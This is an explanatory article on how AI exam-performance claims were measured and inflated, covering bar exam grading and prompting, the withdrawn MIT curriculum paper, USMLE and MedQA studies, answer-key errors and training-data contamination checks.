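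The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 and the people averaged 12.0, with 15 as the usual pass mark. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, just below the best student's 21, while the weakest model scored 8. Akarajaradwong and colleagues write that two of the eight models passed, compared with 15 of the 42 people, and that one could therefore say the models did worse. But GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, so three models passed, and their pass rate of 38% was practically the same as the people's 36%.

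This design addresses most of the objections to the GPT-4 marking. The examiners had an official grading scale and a reference answer for each question, and they ranked the models' work alongside human work without knowing which was which. The design's weakness is that only one examiner marked each question for the whole group.

### How much do examiners disagree?

To find out how much the marks depended on the examiner, Akarajaradwong and colleagues had all three examiners mark the same 15 answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The estimate is rough because there were so few answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

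Most of the disagreement came from three answers to a question about company directors. Each reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the code that justified it. One examiner treated the reasoning as unusable and gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8. The official grading scale did not cover this situation. Without those three answers, the alpha rises to 0.73.

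The strict examiner averaged 4.7 out of 10 across the 15 answers, and the other two averaged about 6.3. That gap is about one mark on a six-point scale. On Katz and colleagues' conversion, marks that much lower would have cut GPT-4's total from 297 to about 264, below the pass mark in New York and most other UBE states. The comparison is reasonable because the Thai examiners, like Katz and colleagues' graders, had not calibrated with each other.

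A real bar exam has some protection against this. If a grader is harsh on everyone, scaling removes the effect by raising all of that grader's marks together. Scaling would not help much if the grader were harsh only on answers with one particular fault, such as a missing citation. Calibration is meant to catch such cases, since graders who had discussed a few of these answers beforehand could have agreed on how to treat the fault.

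### Can another language model do the marking?

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model, called an LLM judge, to mark answers instead. Karp and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the Polish scripts, giving it the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. It marked far more generously than the committee.

| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
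|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 |

The two sets of marks were fairly close on language and style. They differed mostly on the law, where GPT-4o gave all three scripts 28 out of 30 for the provisions on which the committee had given them zero. GPT-4o also barely distinguished between a script the committee thought had some merit and one it considered hopeless. If Karp and colleagues had relied on GPT-4o's marks, they would have reported that all three models passed easily.

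Newer judges did better in the Thai study, where three leading models marked the same 15 answers as the examiners and reached an alpha of 0.77, about twice the examiners' figure. The higher alpha is not enough reason to replace the examiners, because it measures only how much graders agree, and they can agree because they share a blind spot. Akarajaradwong and colleagues then tested 26 models as judges. On the three disputed answers, 22 of them marked close to the two more lenient examiners, and none consistently took the strict examiner's view. A researcher who used only LLM judges would not have learned that qualified examiners disagreed about those answers.

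*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a larger audit, examined how harshly language models mark essays. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses in advance, then had 12 models mark 2,377 school essays in Portuguese and English. The essays had nothing to do with law, but the study is large enough to separate a model's harshness from its ability to tell good essays from bad.

On the Portuguese essays, which are marked out of 1,000, the harshest model averaged 189 points below the human marks and the most lenient averaged 30 above them. Yet all 12 models had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether two graders rank essays similarly, so it would not show on its own that one model was much harsher than another. On the English essays, the models' average marks differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed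 by about 1%.

Those 219 points would be about 44 if scaled to the bar exam's 200 written points. GPT-4 passed by 27 points where the pass mark was 270, so the choice of judge alone could have decided whether it passed.

A standard adjustment can't correct for this, because GPT-4o's marks were far too high in Poland, whereas 11 of Sunkavalli's 12 judges gave the Portuguese essays lower marks than the human markers did. Updates also change how a judge marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays an average of 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had.

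Sunkavalli then adjusted each judge's marks to match a sample of 100 essays marked by people, an exploratory test that was not in the original plan. With a pass mark of 600, one of the harshest judges had failed 56% of all the essays despite passing human marks. The adjustment cut that to 10%, but the judge now passed another 16% that should have failed, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

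## How much does the choice of prompt change the score?

The multiple-choice half of the bar exam needs no human graders, but the score still depends on how the tester words the prompt. A model can get a question right with one prompt and wrong with another, and a tester who tries several prompts has to choose which result to publish.

### Best results and averages

Less than three months before GPT-4 came out, Bommarito and Katz (2022) reported in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* that a version of GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of the questions on an official practice MBE correctly with the "best prompt and parameters".

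Bommarito and Katz tried seven kinds of prompt over 107 runs of the exam. Some asked for a single answer, with or without an explanation, and others for a first choice and a backup. The best prompt, used in 41 of the runs, asked the model to rank its top three choices, and only the first choice counted towards the 50.3%. They could only speculate about why this prompt did better.

They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers change from run to run. This made almost no difference: with the winning prompt, GPT-3.5 averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% at all three temperatures they report. Katz and colleagues later wrote in their GPT-4 paper that the averages across all prompts were much lower, at 42% to 46%. The winning prompt therefore scored between four and eight percentage points above the average, a difference of roughly 9 to 17 questions out of 200.

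For GPT-4, the team instead reported the average, 75.7%, and used it to calculate the total of 297. OpenAI's 298 may come from the best combination of prompt and settings, but the difference hardly matters, because one scaled point corresponds to little more than one question at this level.

The GPT-3.5 paper's headline score was its best case, while the GPT-4 paper's was an average. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly says that the GPT-4 study "presented only the best performances", in contrast to the earlier work on GPT-3.5. Comparing the two headline scores understates the progress between the models. GPT-4's 75.7% is 25 points above GPT-3.5's headline score of 50.3%, but when Katz and colleagues ran both models on the same exam and averaged the runs, GPT-3.5 got 45.1% and the gap was nearly 31 points.

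For the essays, Katz and colleagues tried various prompts, settings and question formats before deciding to split each question into parts. They don't say how many versions they tried, how the marks differed or whether they experimented on questions other than the ones they reported. The average essay mark of 4.2 may therefore be partly due to choosing a favourable format, and averaging the runs can't remove that effect.

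Fernandes and colleagues' own results show how misleading a best score can be. They gave the same 200 multiple-choice questions to Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, in many configurations, varying the answer format, whether the model explained itself before or after answering, and whether the prompt included a worked example. Without extra training, the model averaged 36%, not far above guessing, but its best configuration reached 62%, roughly a passing score.

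Much of this spread came from formatting rather than legal ability. About 30% of the untrained model's responses were so badly formatted that the software could not extract a complete answer. After Fernandes and colleagues trained it on 20 sample questions from each area of law, fewer than 5% of responses had this problem. The average score rose to 52.5%, while the best configuration's score rose only from 62% to 67%.

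### Repeating the GPT-4 test

Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test with GPT-4 to see whether he could reproduce the original score. He used the same two prompts as Katz and colleagues. Both told the model to answer as if it were taking the bar exam and to rank its top three choices, and one also asked for a justification and a legal authority. Katz and colleagues had run each prompt three times at three temperatures, for 18 runs. Martínez added two temperatures and ran each prompt five times at each of the five, for 50 runs.

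GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, compared with 75.7% in the original test. Averages for the ten combinations of prompt and temperature ranged from 75.0% to 76.6%, and neither the temperature nor the choice between the two prompts had a statistically significant effect. Even if Katz and colleagues had reported only their best combination, the score would probably have risen by only a question or two.

But the two prompts were very similar, so Martínez tested two that differed much more, running each five times at the same temperature. The bare prompt contained only "Please answer the following question", the question and the four choices. The tailored prompt started from the best combination in his replication and added several sample bar questions with answers and explanations. Researchers call a prompt with a few worked examples "few-shot" and one with none "zero-shot".

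GPT-4 got 70.9% right with the bare prompt and 79.5% with the tailored one, a difference of about 17 questions. The table shows how this changes its rank among first-time takers. The last two columns include the 140 written points OpenAI reported, and the overall percentiles use Martínez's model of first-time scores.

| Prompt | Correct | MBE score | MBE percentile | Total score | Overall percentile |
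|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 70.9% | 150 | 64th | 290 | 53rd |
| Original two prompts | 75.6% | 158 | 79th | 298 | 62nd |
| Tailored, few-shot | 79.5% | 164 | 87th | 304 | 68th |

GPT-4 passes in every UBE state with any of these prompts, but its rank on the multiple-choice half varies by 23 percentile points depending on the prompt. Among people who passed the exam, the range is wider, from the 48th percentile to the 82nd. Any report of a model's percentile should therefore name both the prompt and the reference group.

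Martínez's experiment can't show which part of the tailored prompt helped, because clearer formatting, a mention of the bar exam, a request for ranked choices and the worked examples were all added to the bare prompt at once. He also chose the tailored prompt's starting point because it had scored highest on the same exam, so a little of the 79.5% may be luck.

### How picking the best score inflates it

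How much luck a best score contains depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose that a model would get 76% right on an endless supply of bar questions. On any particular exam of 200 questions it will do slightly better or worse, depending on which questions come up. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is:

standard error = √(0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.03, or 3 percentage points

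Suppose a tester tries ten equally good prompts, uses a different exam for each and publishes the highest score. On average, the best of ten scores is about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. The tester would report nearly 81% for a model whose real level is 76%, and would credit the gain to a prompt no better than the other nine. The extra 4.6 percentage points equal seven or eight scaled points on the MBE.

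Testers usually give every prompt the same 200 questions, though, which limits the effect. If those questions happen to suit the model, all ten scores rise together, so the tester can gain only from differences between runs on the same questions.

An invented example shows how much smaller those differences can be. Suppose the model always gets 140 of the 200 questions right, always gets 36 wrong and has an even chance on the other 24. It still averages 76%, but only its results on those 24 questions vary between runs, so the standard deviation of a single run is about 1.2 points instead of 3. Averaging five runs for each prompt cuts it to about 0.5.

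| Equally good prompts tried | Best score, new questions each time | Best score, same questions, one run each | Best score, same questions, five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 77.7% | 76.7% | 76.3% |
| 5 | 79.5% | 77.4% | 76.6% |
| 10 | 80.6% | 77.9% | 76.8% |
| 20 | 81.6% | 78.3% | 77.0% |

The last column fits Martínez's replication well. He ran each of his ten combinations five times, and the best scored 1.0 point above the average, compared with the 0.8 predicted in the example. Random variation alone could therefore explain the differences among the ten combinations, but it could not plausibly explain the 8.6-point gap between the bare and tailored prompts, or most of what the winning prompt added to GPT-3.5's score in 2022.

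A prompt may also do well by luck, because it suits the particular questions on one exam. It will then score highly on every repeated run of that exam but not on the next exam, so the tester needs new questions to detect this.

### Tuning on one exam and scoring on another

OpenAI used new questions for most of the other exams in its GPT-4 report. For each multiple-choice section, it obtained two exams of the same type. It adjusted its prompts and methods on one, then ran the other, called the held-out exam, once for the final score. Any luck in choosing a prompt that suited the first exam therefore doesn't carry over to the final score. A single run on 200 new questions still has a standard error of about 3 points, but the error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

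OpenAI describes some exceptions. It had no second exam for the biology olympiad or for the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, a set of practice questions for doctors, so it ran each once, using the method it had settled on for AP Biology. It also ran the essay questions only once, without tuning the prompt or temperature, because human graders took too long. None of this favours the model, since OpenAI didn't choose among several results. OpenAI did rerun the held-out exams for two maths competitions, after finding a bug that had cut the model's answers short.

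The bar exam is a more important exception. Neither OpenAI nor Katz and colleagues, who ran it, describe setting a bar exam aside, although the main text of OpenAI's report says that its final results come from held-out exams. A reader would assume that these include the bar exam, since it is the best known.

The multiple-choice half still had some of the same protection. Katz and colleagues reused prompt styles that Bommarito and Katz had developed in the 2022 study on an older model and an older practice exam, then reported an average on a newer exam.

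The change of exam may matter, because GPT-3.5 scored about 50% on the older exam with the winning prompt and 45.1% on the newer exam. If Katz and colleagues gave it the same two prompts as GPT-4, both of which used the winning top-three ranking, it lost about five points on new questions with the same kind of prompt. The newer exam may have been harder, or the prompt may have suited the older one better. The drop could also reasonably be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference between two such exams is about five points.

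OpenAI's table also mixes prompting methods. OpenAI used few-shot prompts for its own multiple-choice tests, but the bar exam result is zero-shot. Martínez's results with a tailored prompt suggest that GPT-4 would probably have scored a few points higher on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam with OpenAI's usual method.

### The MIT curriculum claim

Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) made a much more dramatic claim, which spread on Twitter in June 2023. *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* reported that GPT-4 had achieved "a perfect solve rate" on questions from the courses required for MIT degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They had collected 4,550 questions from problem sets and exams, and the perfect score was on a test set of 288 without images.

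GPT-4 got 90% on its first attempt. Zhang and colleagues then retried the questions that had not received full marks. They first gave GPT-4 worked examples, which raised the total to 93%. Asking it to reason step by step raised the total to 95%, and asking it to criticise its own answer raised it to 97%. Finally, having it answer as various experts raised the total to 100%. GPT-4 also graded the answers by comparing them with the known solutions.

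With this procedure the score could only go up, because questions that received full marks were never asked again, even if the model had answered them correctly by luck, and every failed question got another try. Students in a real exam can't keep submitting answers until the examiner accepts one. The rising totals don't show that worked examples or self-criticism helped, because asking the same question again in the same words would also have turned some failures into passes.

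Retrying individual questions inflates a score far more than choosing the best complete run. In the invented example above, publishing the best of five complete runs raises the score from 76% to about 77.4%. If the tester instead retries each missed question until the model gets it right, up to four times, the model answers almost all of the 24 uncertain questions correctly and scores about 81.6%.

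An unreliable grader makes this worse. If a grader accepts one in ten wrong answers, a model that can't solve a problem has a 41% chance of getting credit for it within five independent attempts. With enough retries, the score approaches 100% regardless of the model's ability.

The grading seems to have been unreliable. For *What follows is a critical analysis*, three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, reran the first attempts and began checking the answers by hand, with help from outside experts. Of the first 96 answers they graded, about 58% were correct, 32% were wrong, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. These grades were preliminary, and the students had not yet double-checked them. But even if the rest all counted as correct, GPT-4 would have scored about 68% rather than 90%, before any retries.

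The students also found problems with the questions. The technology site Wccftech (2023) reported that, according to Chowdhuri, the dataset included ten questions that nobody could solve, so a perfect score should have been impossible. Some of the worked examples also gave away the solution, evidently because Zhang and colleagues had chosen the questions most similar to the one they were asking.

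The paper's last author, Iddo Drori, withdrew it on 24 June, nine days after posting it. The withdrawal notice cites a lack of permission to release the data and doesn't mention the grading or the retries. On the same day, three co-authors who were MIT professors issued a statement. Wccftech quotes them as saying that Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors and despite warnings about problems that needed correcting. They also said that GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree.

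Katz and colleagues did nothing like this on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, where they ran the whole exam each time and had an official answer key.

### When a tuned prompt is fair

A prompt that includes a few sample questions can still give a fair score, provided that the samples don't reveal any answers on the test. Bommarito and Katz point out that most human candidates pay for a preparation course after law school, partly to learn how to read and answer the bar exam's questions. Sample questions give a model a small part of that preparation.

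A low score can also reflect the prompt rather than the model's ability. Llama 3 8B did badly in many configurations because the software couldn't read its answers, and training it to use the right format recovered many of the lost marks. Martínez notes more generally that a model's failure in one setting isn't reliable evidence that it can't do the task. Katz and colleagues similarly called their zero-shot results "the floor, not the ceiling".

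The right prompt depends on what the tester wants to know. Martínez's 70.9% is the better guide to what an ordinary user will get by pasting in a legal problem. His 79.5% is closer to what a company, such as a legal software maker, could get from GPT-4 by designing its own prompts. It is also more useful to anyone watching for risky abilities, because a poor prompt could make a model look less capable than it is.

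## How were the medical licensing claims built, and what changed on review?

Claims about the medical exam came before the bar exam result. Weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers reported that it scored near the pass mark on the USMLE. Although the tests were mostly multiple choice and nobody had to mark an essay, the testers still had to decide which questions to use, what to do when a model gave no clear answer, and what score to treat as a pass.

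### ChatGPT and the unclear answers

Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, used 376 official sample questions that the USMLE program released in June 2022. They report removing the questions with images, since ChatGPT could read only text. They put each remaining question to ChatGPT in three formats: with no answer options, as the original multiple-choice question, and as multiple choice with a request to explain every option. Physicians then judged each answer accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate.

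They reported every result twice, first leaving out the indeterminate answers and then counting them against ChatGPT.

| Format | Indeterminate answers | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No options | Left out | 75.0% | 61.5% | 68.8% |
| No options | Counted as wrong | 45.4% | 54.1% | 61.5% |
| Multiple choice | Left out | 55.8% | 59.1% | 61.3% |
| Multiple choice | Counted as wrong | 36.1% | 56.9% | 55.7% |
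| Multiple choice, explained | Left out | 64.5% | 52.4% | 65.2% |
| Multiple choice, explained | Counted as wrong | 41.2% | 49.5% | 59.8% |

Kung and colleagues took the pass mark to be about 60%. ChatGPT exceeds that in six of the nine results that leave out indeterminate answers, but in only one of the nine that count them. A human candidate gets no credit for an unanswered USMLE question. If ChatGPT's indeterminate answers are marked the same way on the original multiple-choice questions, it scores below the pass mark on all three Steps.

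In their December 2022 draft, which listed ChatGPT as an author, Kung and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT was "comfortably within the passing range". In the journal version, published on 9 February 2023, they wrote that it "now approaches the passing range". By then the medical news sites MedPage Today and Medscape had already reported in headlines that AI had passed the exam.

The two versions also differ on how many questions ChatGPT answered. The draft gives 305, including 93 from Step 1. The journal version gives 350, including 119 from Step 1, although its figures for the three Steps add up to 343. The Step 1 percentages in both versions fit a total of 119. For example, 36.1% is 43 out of 119, and no whole number out of 93 gives that percentage. The full Step 1 set had only about 120 questions, 27 of them with images or other non-text material, so Kung and colleagues seem to have left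 nearly all of those 27 in. This may help explain why about a third of ChatGPT's Step 1 answers were indeterminate.

### The examiners' own test

The day after the journal version appeared, USMLE (2023) responded that there was "insufficient evidence" that AI could pass the exam. It noted that the studies had left out questions with pictures and heart sounds, as well as the simulated cases.

Five employees of NBME, which co-owns the exam, then ran their own test, reported in *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment* (Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023). They gave ChatGPT the text of all 377 sample questions they found on the USMLE website, including those with images, which it couldn't see. They asked each question three times and counted an answer as correct only if ChatGPT chose the official answer and no other.

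ChatGPT averaged 63% on Step 1, 70% on Step 2 and 60% on Step 3. It did better under strict marking by NBME's staff than it had under Kung and colleagues' strict count. Yaneva and colleagues concluded that the results for Steps 1 and 2 were consistent with passing.

They did not extend this to Step 3. The Step 3 sample questions were easier than those on the real exam, and the test left out the simulated cases, which count towards a candidate's score. Yaneva and colleagues write that only one Step 3 run fell below 60%, but their table shows two, at 59.1% and 58.4%.

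ChatGPT also got 76 of the 377 questions (20%) right in some runs and wrong in others. It did worst on questions about statistics, epidemiology, research ethics and regulation, where it got 32% right, compared with 67% on everything else.

### GPT-4 and the pictures it could not see

GPT-4 did far better in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), which tested it on two sets of official practice material bought from NBME. Four of the five authors worked at Microsoft and the fifth at OpenAI. They tried a zero-shot prompt and a few-shot prompt with five worked examples picked at random from the other questions in the same set.

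| Practice material | Prompt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessments (2,173 questions) | Zero-shot | 83.5% | 84.8% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Self-assessments (2,173 questions) | Five examples | 85.2% | 89.5% | 83.5% | 86.7% |
| Sample exam (376 questions) | Zero-shot | 80.7% | 81.7% | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Sample exam (376 questions) | Five examples | 85.7% | 83.3% | 90.7% | 86.7% |

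In their introduction, Nori and colleagues call the averages of nearly 87% zero-shot results, but their tables show that they came from the prompts with examples. The true zero-shot averages are about two to three points lower. The mistake doesn't affect their main claim, that GPT-4 beat the approximate pass mark by more than 20 points.

GPT-4 was given only the text of questions that came with images, graphs or charts, which made up 14% of the self-assessments and 13% of the sample exam. With no examples in the prompt, it got 68% of these right in the self-assessments and 76% in the sample exam, compared with about 86% of the text-only questions in both sets. In one question, a man has had heartburn for ten years after late meals and spicy food, and a photograph shows the lower end of his oesophagus. GPT-4 correctly chose the cause of acid reflux, because the man's history is enough to suggest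 it. Correct answers to such questions therefore don't show whether GPT-4 could read a scan. Including these questions lowered its average slightly.

Nori and colleagues also avoided indeterminate answers by using a software setting that steered the model towards one of the valid answer letters. They tested GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, in the same way, so we can compare three tests of closely related models on nearly the same sample questions.

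| Multiple-choice test | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kung and colleagues, unclear answers counted as wrong | 36% | 57% | 56% |
| Kung and colleagues, unclear answers left out | 56% | 59% | 61% |
| Nori and colleagues, model steered to a valid letter | 51% | 61% | 58% |
| Yaneva and colleagues, average of three runs | 63% | 70% | 60% |

The Step 1 scores range from 36% to 63%. Marking rules explain only part of this range, because the researchers also used different versions of the model and didn't all include the same questions. ChatGPT scored so close to 60% that these choices determined whether it seemed to pass. They would not have mattered for GPT-4, which scored far above 60%.

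### Why 60% is only a rough pass mark

The 60% figure comes from USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts*, which says that candidates "typically must answer approximately 60 percent of items correctly". The exact percentage varies between Steps and between versions of the same Step, because the pass mark is a scaled score, as it is on the bar exam. USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring* gives the pass mark as 218 for Step 2 and 200 for Step 3.

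Nobody can work out a scaled score for practice questions that NBME hasn't matched to the real exam. In *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?* (Gilson, Safranek and colleagues, 2023), whether ChatGPT "passed" Step 1 depended on where the questions came from. It got 64% right on official Step 1 questions without images, but only 44% on Step 1 questions from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank for medical students. On Step 2 it got 58% and 42%, respectively.

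The official sample sets are also small. A score of 63% on 120 questions has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, so ChatGPT's Step 1 average in the examiners' test is too close to 60% to tell whether it would pass.

A bare pass is also a much weaker result than it sounds. A model that just passed Step 2 would rank near the bottom of first-time test takers from accredited US and Canadian medical schools. Only 4% of them scored below 220, which is just above the current pass mark, and the average in 2023–24 was 249 (USMLE, 2024).

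### Med-PaLM and the word "expert"

Google's researchers based their claims on MedQA, a public dataset of USMLE-style questions. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) reported that Flan-PaLM, a general-purpose model, answered 67.6% of MedQA's test questions correctly. The paper describes them in one place as USMLE questions and in another as USMLE "style" questions. The second is accurate. Yaneva and colleagues explain that MedQA contains some official sample questions, but that its creators took the vast majority from exam preparation websites. Its difficulty may not match the real exam's, so even a rough 60% pass mark can't be applied to MedQA scores.

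Singhal and colleagues then adapted Flan-PaLM to give better written answers to the public's medical questions and called the result Med-PaLM. Their next paper, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023), names Med-PaLM in its abstract as the first model to exceed a "passing" score, with 67.2%, but credits Flan-PaLM in its introduction. The difference matters because a model could exceed the supposed pass mark and still regularly give dangerous advice. Clinicians judged that 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's written answers could lead to harm, compared with 5.8% of Med-PaLM's and 6.5% of those written by clinicians.

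The 2023 paper that introduced Med-PaLM 2 reported a record headline score of 86.5% on MedQA. That score came from a version whose final training used only MedQA questions. The main version scored slightly lower, at 85.4%. The paper's other headline result, that physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria, came from the main version. The abstract presents both results under one name, so a reader would assume that a single model achieved them.

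The Med-PaLM 2 paper's title includes "towards expert-level", and its conclusion describes progress towards physician-level answers. Others dropped the word "towards". For example, *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says that Med-PaLM 2 "consistently performed at the 'expert' physician level" on exam questions, with a score of 85%. Singhal and colleagues' tables of multiple-choice results compare Med-PaLM 2 only with other models. Without physicians' scores on the same questions, there is no way to tell whether 85% is an expert's score or a beginner's.

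### How voting and searching raised the scores

The main version of Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% on MedQA with an ordinary few-shot prompt. Singhal and colleagues raised the score to 85.4% by changing only how they prompted it.

Two methods, used together, first raised the score to 83.7%. In chain-of-thought prompting, the worked examples include step-by-step explanations, so the model also reasons through a question before answering. In self-consistency, the model answers each question 11 times, with some randomness, and its most common answer counts.

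Majority voting helps when a model is right more often than not. If a model is choosing between two options and picks the correct one 60% of the time, the majority answer from 11 attempts will be correct about 75% of the time. If it picks the correct one only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to about 25%.

Singhal and colleagues then added a method called ensemble refinement. The model again writes 11 explanations and answers, then takes them all as input and writes an improved answer. It does this second step 33 times, and the most common final answer is the one scored. Each exam question therefore takes 44 responses. Unlike the retries in the MIT study, this method doesn't use the answer key, so the gain is genuine.

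Comparisons between models are misleading when only one model's score relies on extra methods such as voting. Singhal and colleagues compared Med-PaLM 2's best score, 86.5%, with the 81.4% that GPT-4 got with five examples in the prompt. With the same number of examples and no voting, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7%, slightly below GPT-4. The extra methods also don't always help. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, they lowered Med-PaLM 2's score from 79.2% to 75.0%.

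*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 later reached 90.2% on MedQA with a more elaborate prompting method called Medprompt. In the same paper, Google's next medical model, Med-Gemini, scored 91.1% with web search and 87.2% without it. When using search, the model first reasons through a question several times. If its answers disagree, it writes search queries aimed at the disagreement, reads the results and tries again, for up to four rounds.

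The 87.2% is the fairer figure to compare with a human exam result, because candidates can't look anything up, while 91.1% is more relevant to a clinic with internet access. Even in a clinic, the benefit of looking things up depends on finding the right material. Nguyen, Ruan and Chen (*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*, 2026) gave a small Llama model passages from a standard textbook, and its score on 350 questions rose only from 50% to 57%.

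### Errors in MedQA's answer key

Saab and colleagues also checked the MedQA test set. They had at least three US physicians answer each of the 1,273 questions, assess the official answer and say whether any information was missing. They estimate that 7.4% of the questions, or about 94, are unfit for testing: 3.8% lack something needed to answer them, such as a figure or a lab result, 2.9% probably have the wrong official answer, and 0.7% have more than one defensible answer.

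A physician who reviews the questions can easily recognise the faults. One question in *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, depends on an ECG that the dataset doesn't contain. Another refers to "the summary above" when there is no summary.

The 7.4% is a cautious estimate, because Saab and colleagues excluded a question only if all three physicians on a panel agreed. When they required only a majority, they removed up to 20.9% of the questions. Harder questions also seem to have disputed answers more often. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) selected 319 MedQA questions, four fifths of which GPT-4 had got wrong, and gave them to two clinicians without the answer key. Neither clinician chose the official answer on 97 of them. Some of these questions may simply be difficult, and differences between British and American practice may explain some of the disagreement.

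Removing the faulty questions raised Med-Gemini's score only slightly, from 91.1% to 91.8%. For the rise to be that small, the model must have given the official answer to roughly four fifths of the faulty questions. It could have guessed the official answer when a question's figure was missing, as GPT-4 did with the heartburn question. It may also have learned patterns in the dataset, since Google had trained it on other MedQA questions.

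A perfect score on MedQA would be a warning sign, because about 37 of the official answers are probably wrong and a model could get full marks only by giving the same wrong answers. Someone who always gave the medically correct answer would score about 97% at most. The best models are already close to that limit. *MedXpertQA* (2025) lists OpenAI's o1 at 96.0% on MedQA, but only 44.7% on the harder questions written for MedXpertQA. Developers who announce a perfect "USMLE" score should therefore state which questions the model answered, how they dealt with faulty ones, and whether the model could search for answers.

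One easy way to find suspect questions is to look for those that every model gets wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve models it tested missed. In one, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, while the official answer was to check the pulse. No clinician has reviewed the 107 questions, so some may just be hard.

### The worldwide results

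*Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) combined 120 results from 41 studies published up to June 2025. Its abstract mentions ten exam systems, but its table of studies lists 14, including those of Chile and Saudi Arabia. Of the 16 models, 13 averaged above 60%.

| Model | Average accuracy | Number of results |
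|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95.4% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 89.4% | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 82.7% | 45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.3% | 32 |

GPT-4's average is close to the 84% that Nori and colleagues found with a zero-shot prompt. Kasagga and colleagues left out preprints, and their 41 studies include neither Nori and colleagues' paper nor Google's, so GPT-4's average separately supports the Microsoft result. GPT-3.5's average suggests that the early headlines about ChatGPT were premature. After adjusting for the model, Kasagga and colleagues found that accuracy was about eight points lower on exams in Chinese, and seven points lower on exams in Japanese, than on exams in English.

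The meta-analysis is much less useful as a check on the studies' quality. Kasagga and colleagues rated each study on its questions, its prompting, its answer key and whether it tested all models the same way. They rated no study at high risk of bias. All 41 studies got the best rating for prompting and for consistency, including Kung and colleagues' study with its two sets of results. Twelve studies lost marks for their questions, but only because they used fewer than 200. The ratings did not cover whether the questions were already in the models' training data.

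The meta-analysis may also count MedQA, a research dataset, as a licensing exam. Its table lists a study by Samuel and colleagues as a test on the USMLE with 1,273 questions, exactly the size of the MedQA test set. The meta-analysis rates that study's answer key as low risk, since the only key that raised any concern was for an exam translated from Persian.

Kasagga and colleagues apply the same 60% threshold to every country, although it is only an approximation even for the American exam. An average also counts all mistakes equally, whereas Japan's licensing exam fails candidates who choose too many options that would seriously endanger a patient, regardless of their total score. A model's percentage on the Japanese exam therefore isn't enough to establish that it would have passed.

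## Had the models already seen the questions?

Developers train language models on text from much of the public web, including old exam papers, answer keys and exam forum threads. If that text contains a test's questions or answers, or close copies of them, researchers call the test contaminated. A model may then recall an answer from its training data, and nobody can tell from its score how it would do on new questions. Human candidates practise on old papers too, but their real exam has mostly new questions, while most tests of language models used old ones.

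### OpenAI's search of its training data

For a model like GPT-4, only the developer can search the training data directly. OpenAI did so for the exams in its GPT-4 report, in four steps:

1. Remove all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training data, leaving only letters and numbers.
2. Pick three strings of 50 characters at random from each question, or take the whole question if it is shorter than that.
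3. Search the training data for these strings, and count the question as contaminated if any of them turns up.
4. Score the exam again without the contaminated questions, and report the lower of the two scores.

| Exam | Questions with a match | GPT-4's score | Score without the matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 298 | 298 |
| LSAT | 39% | 163 | 169 |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 163 | 165 |
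| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 19% | 75% | 75% |
| SAT Math | 7% | 710 | 700 |
| AP English Literature | 92% | 2 out of 5 | not calculated |

Removing the matches raised scores about as often as it lowered them, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on its results.

Without the matched questions, GPT-4's LSAT score rises from about the 88th percentile to the 97th, because it got only 64% of the 39 matched questions right, compared with 84% of the other 61. Having seen a question should not make it harder, so the matched questions were probably more difficult. In some matches, the model may also have seen only the published source of a reading passage, not the question itself.

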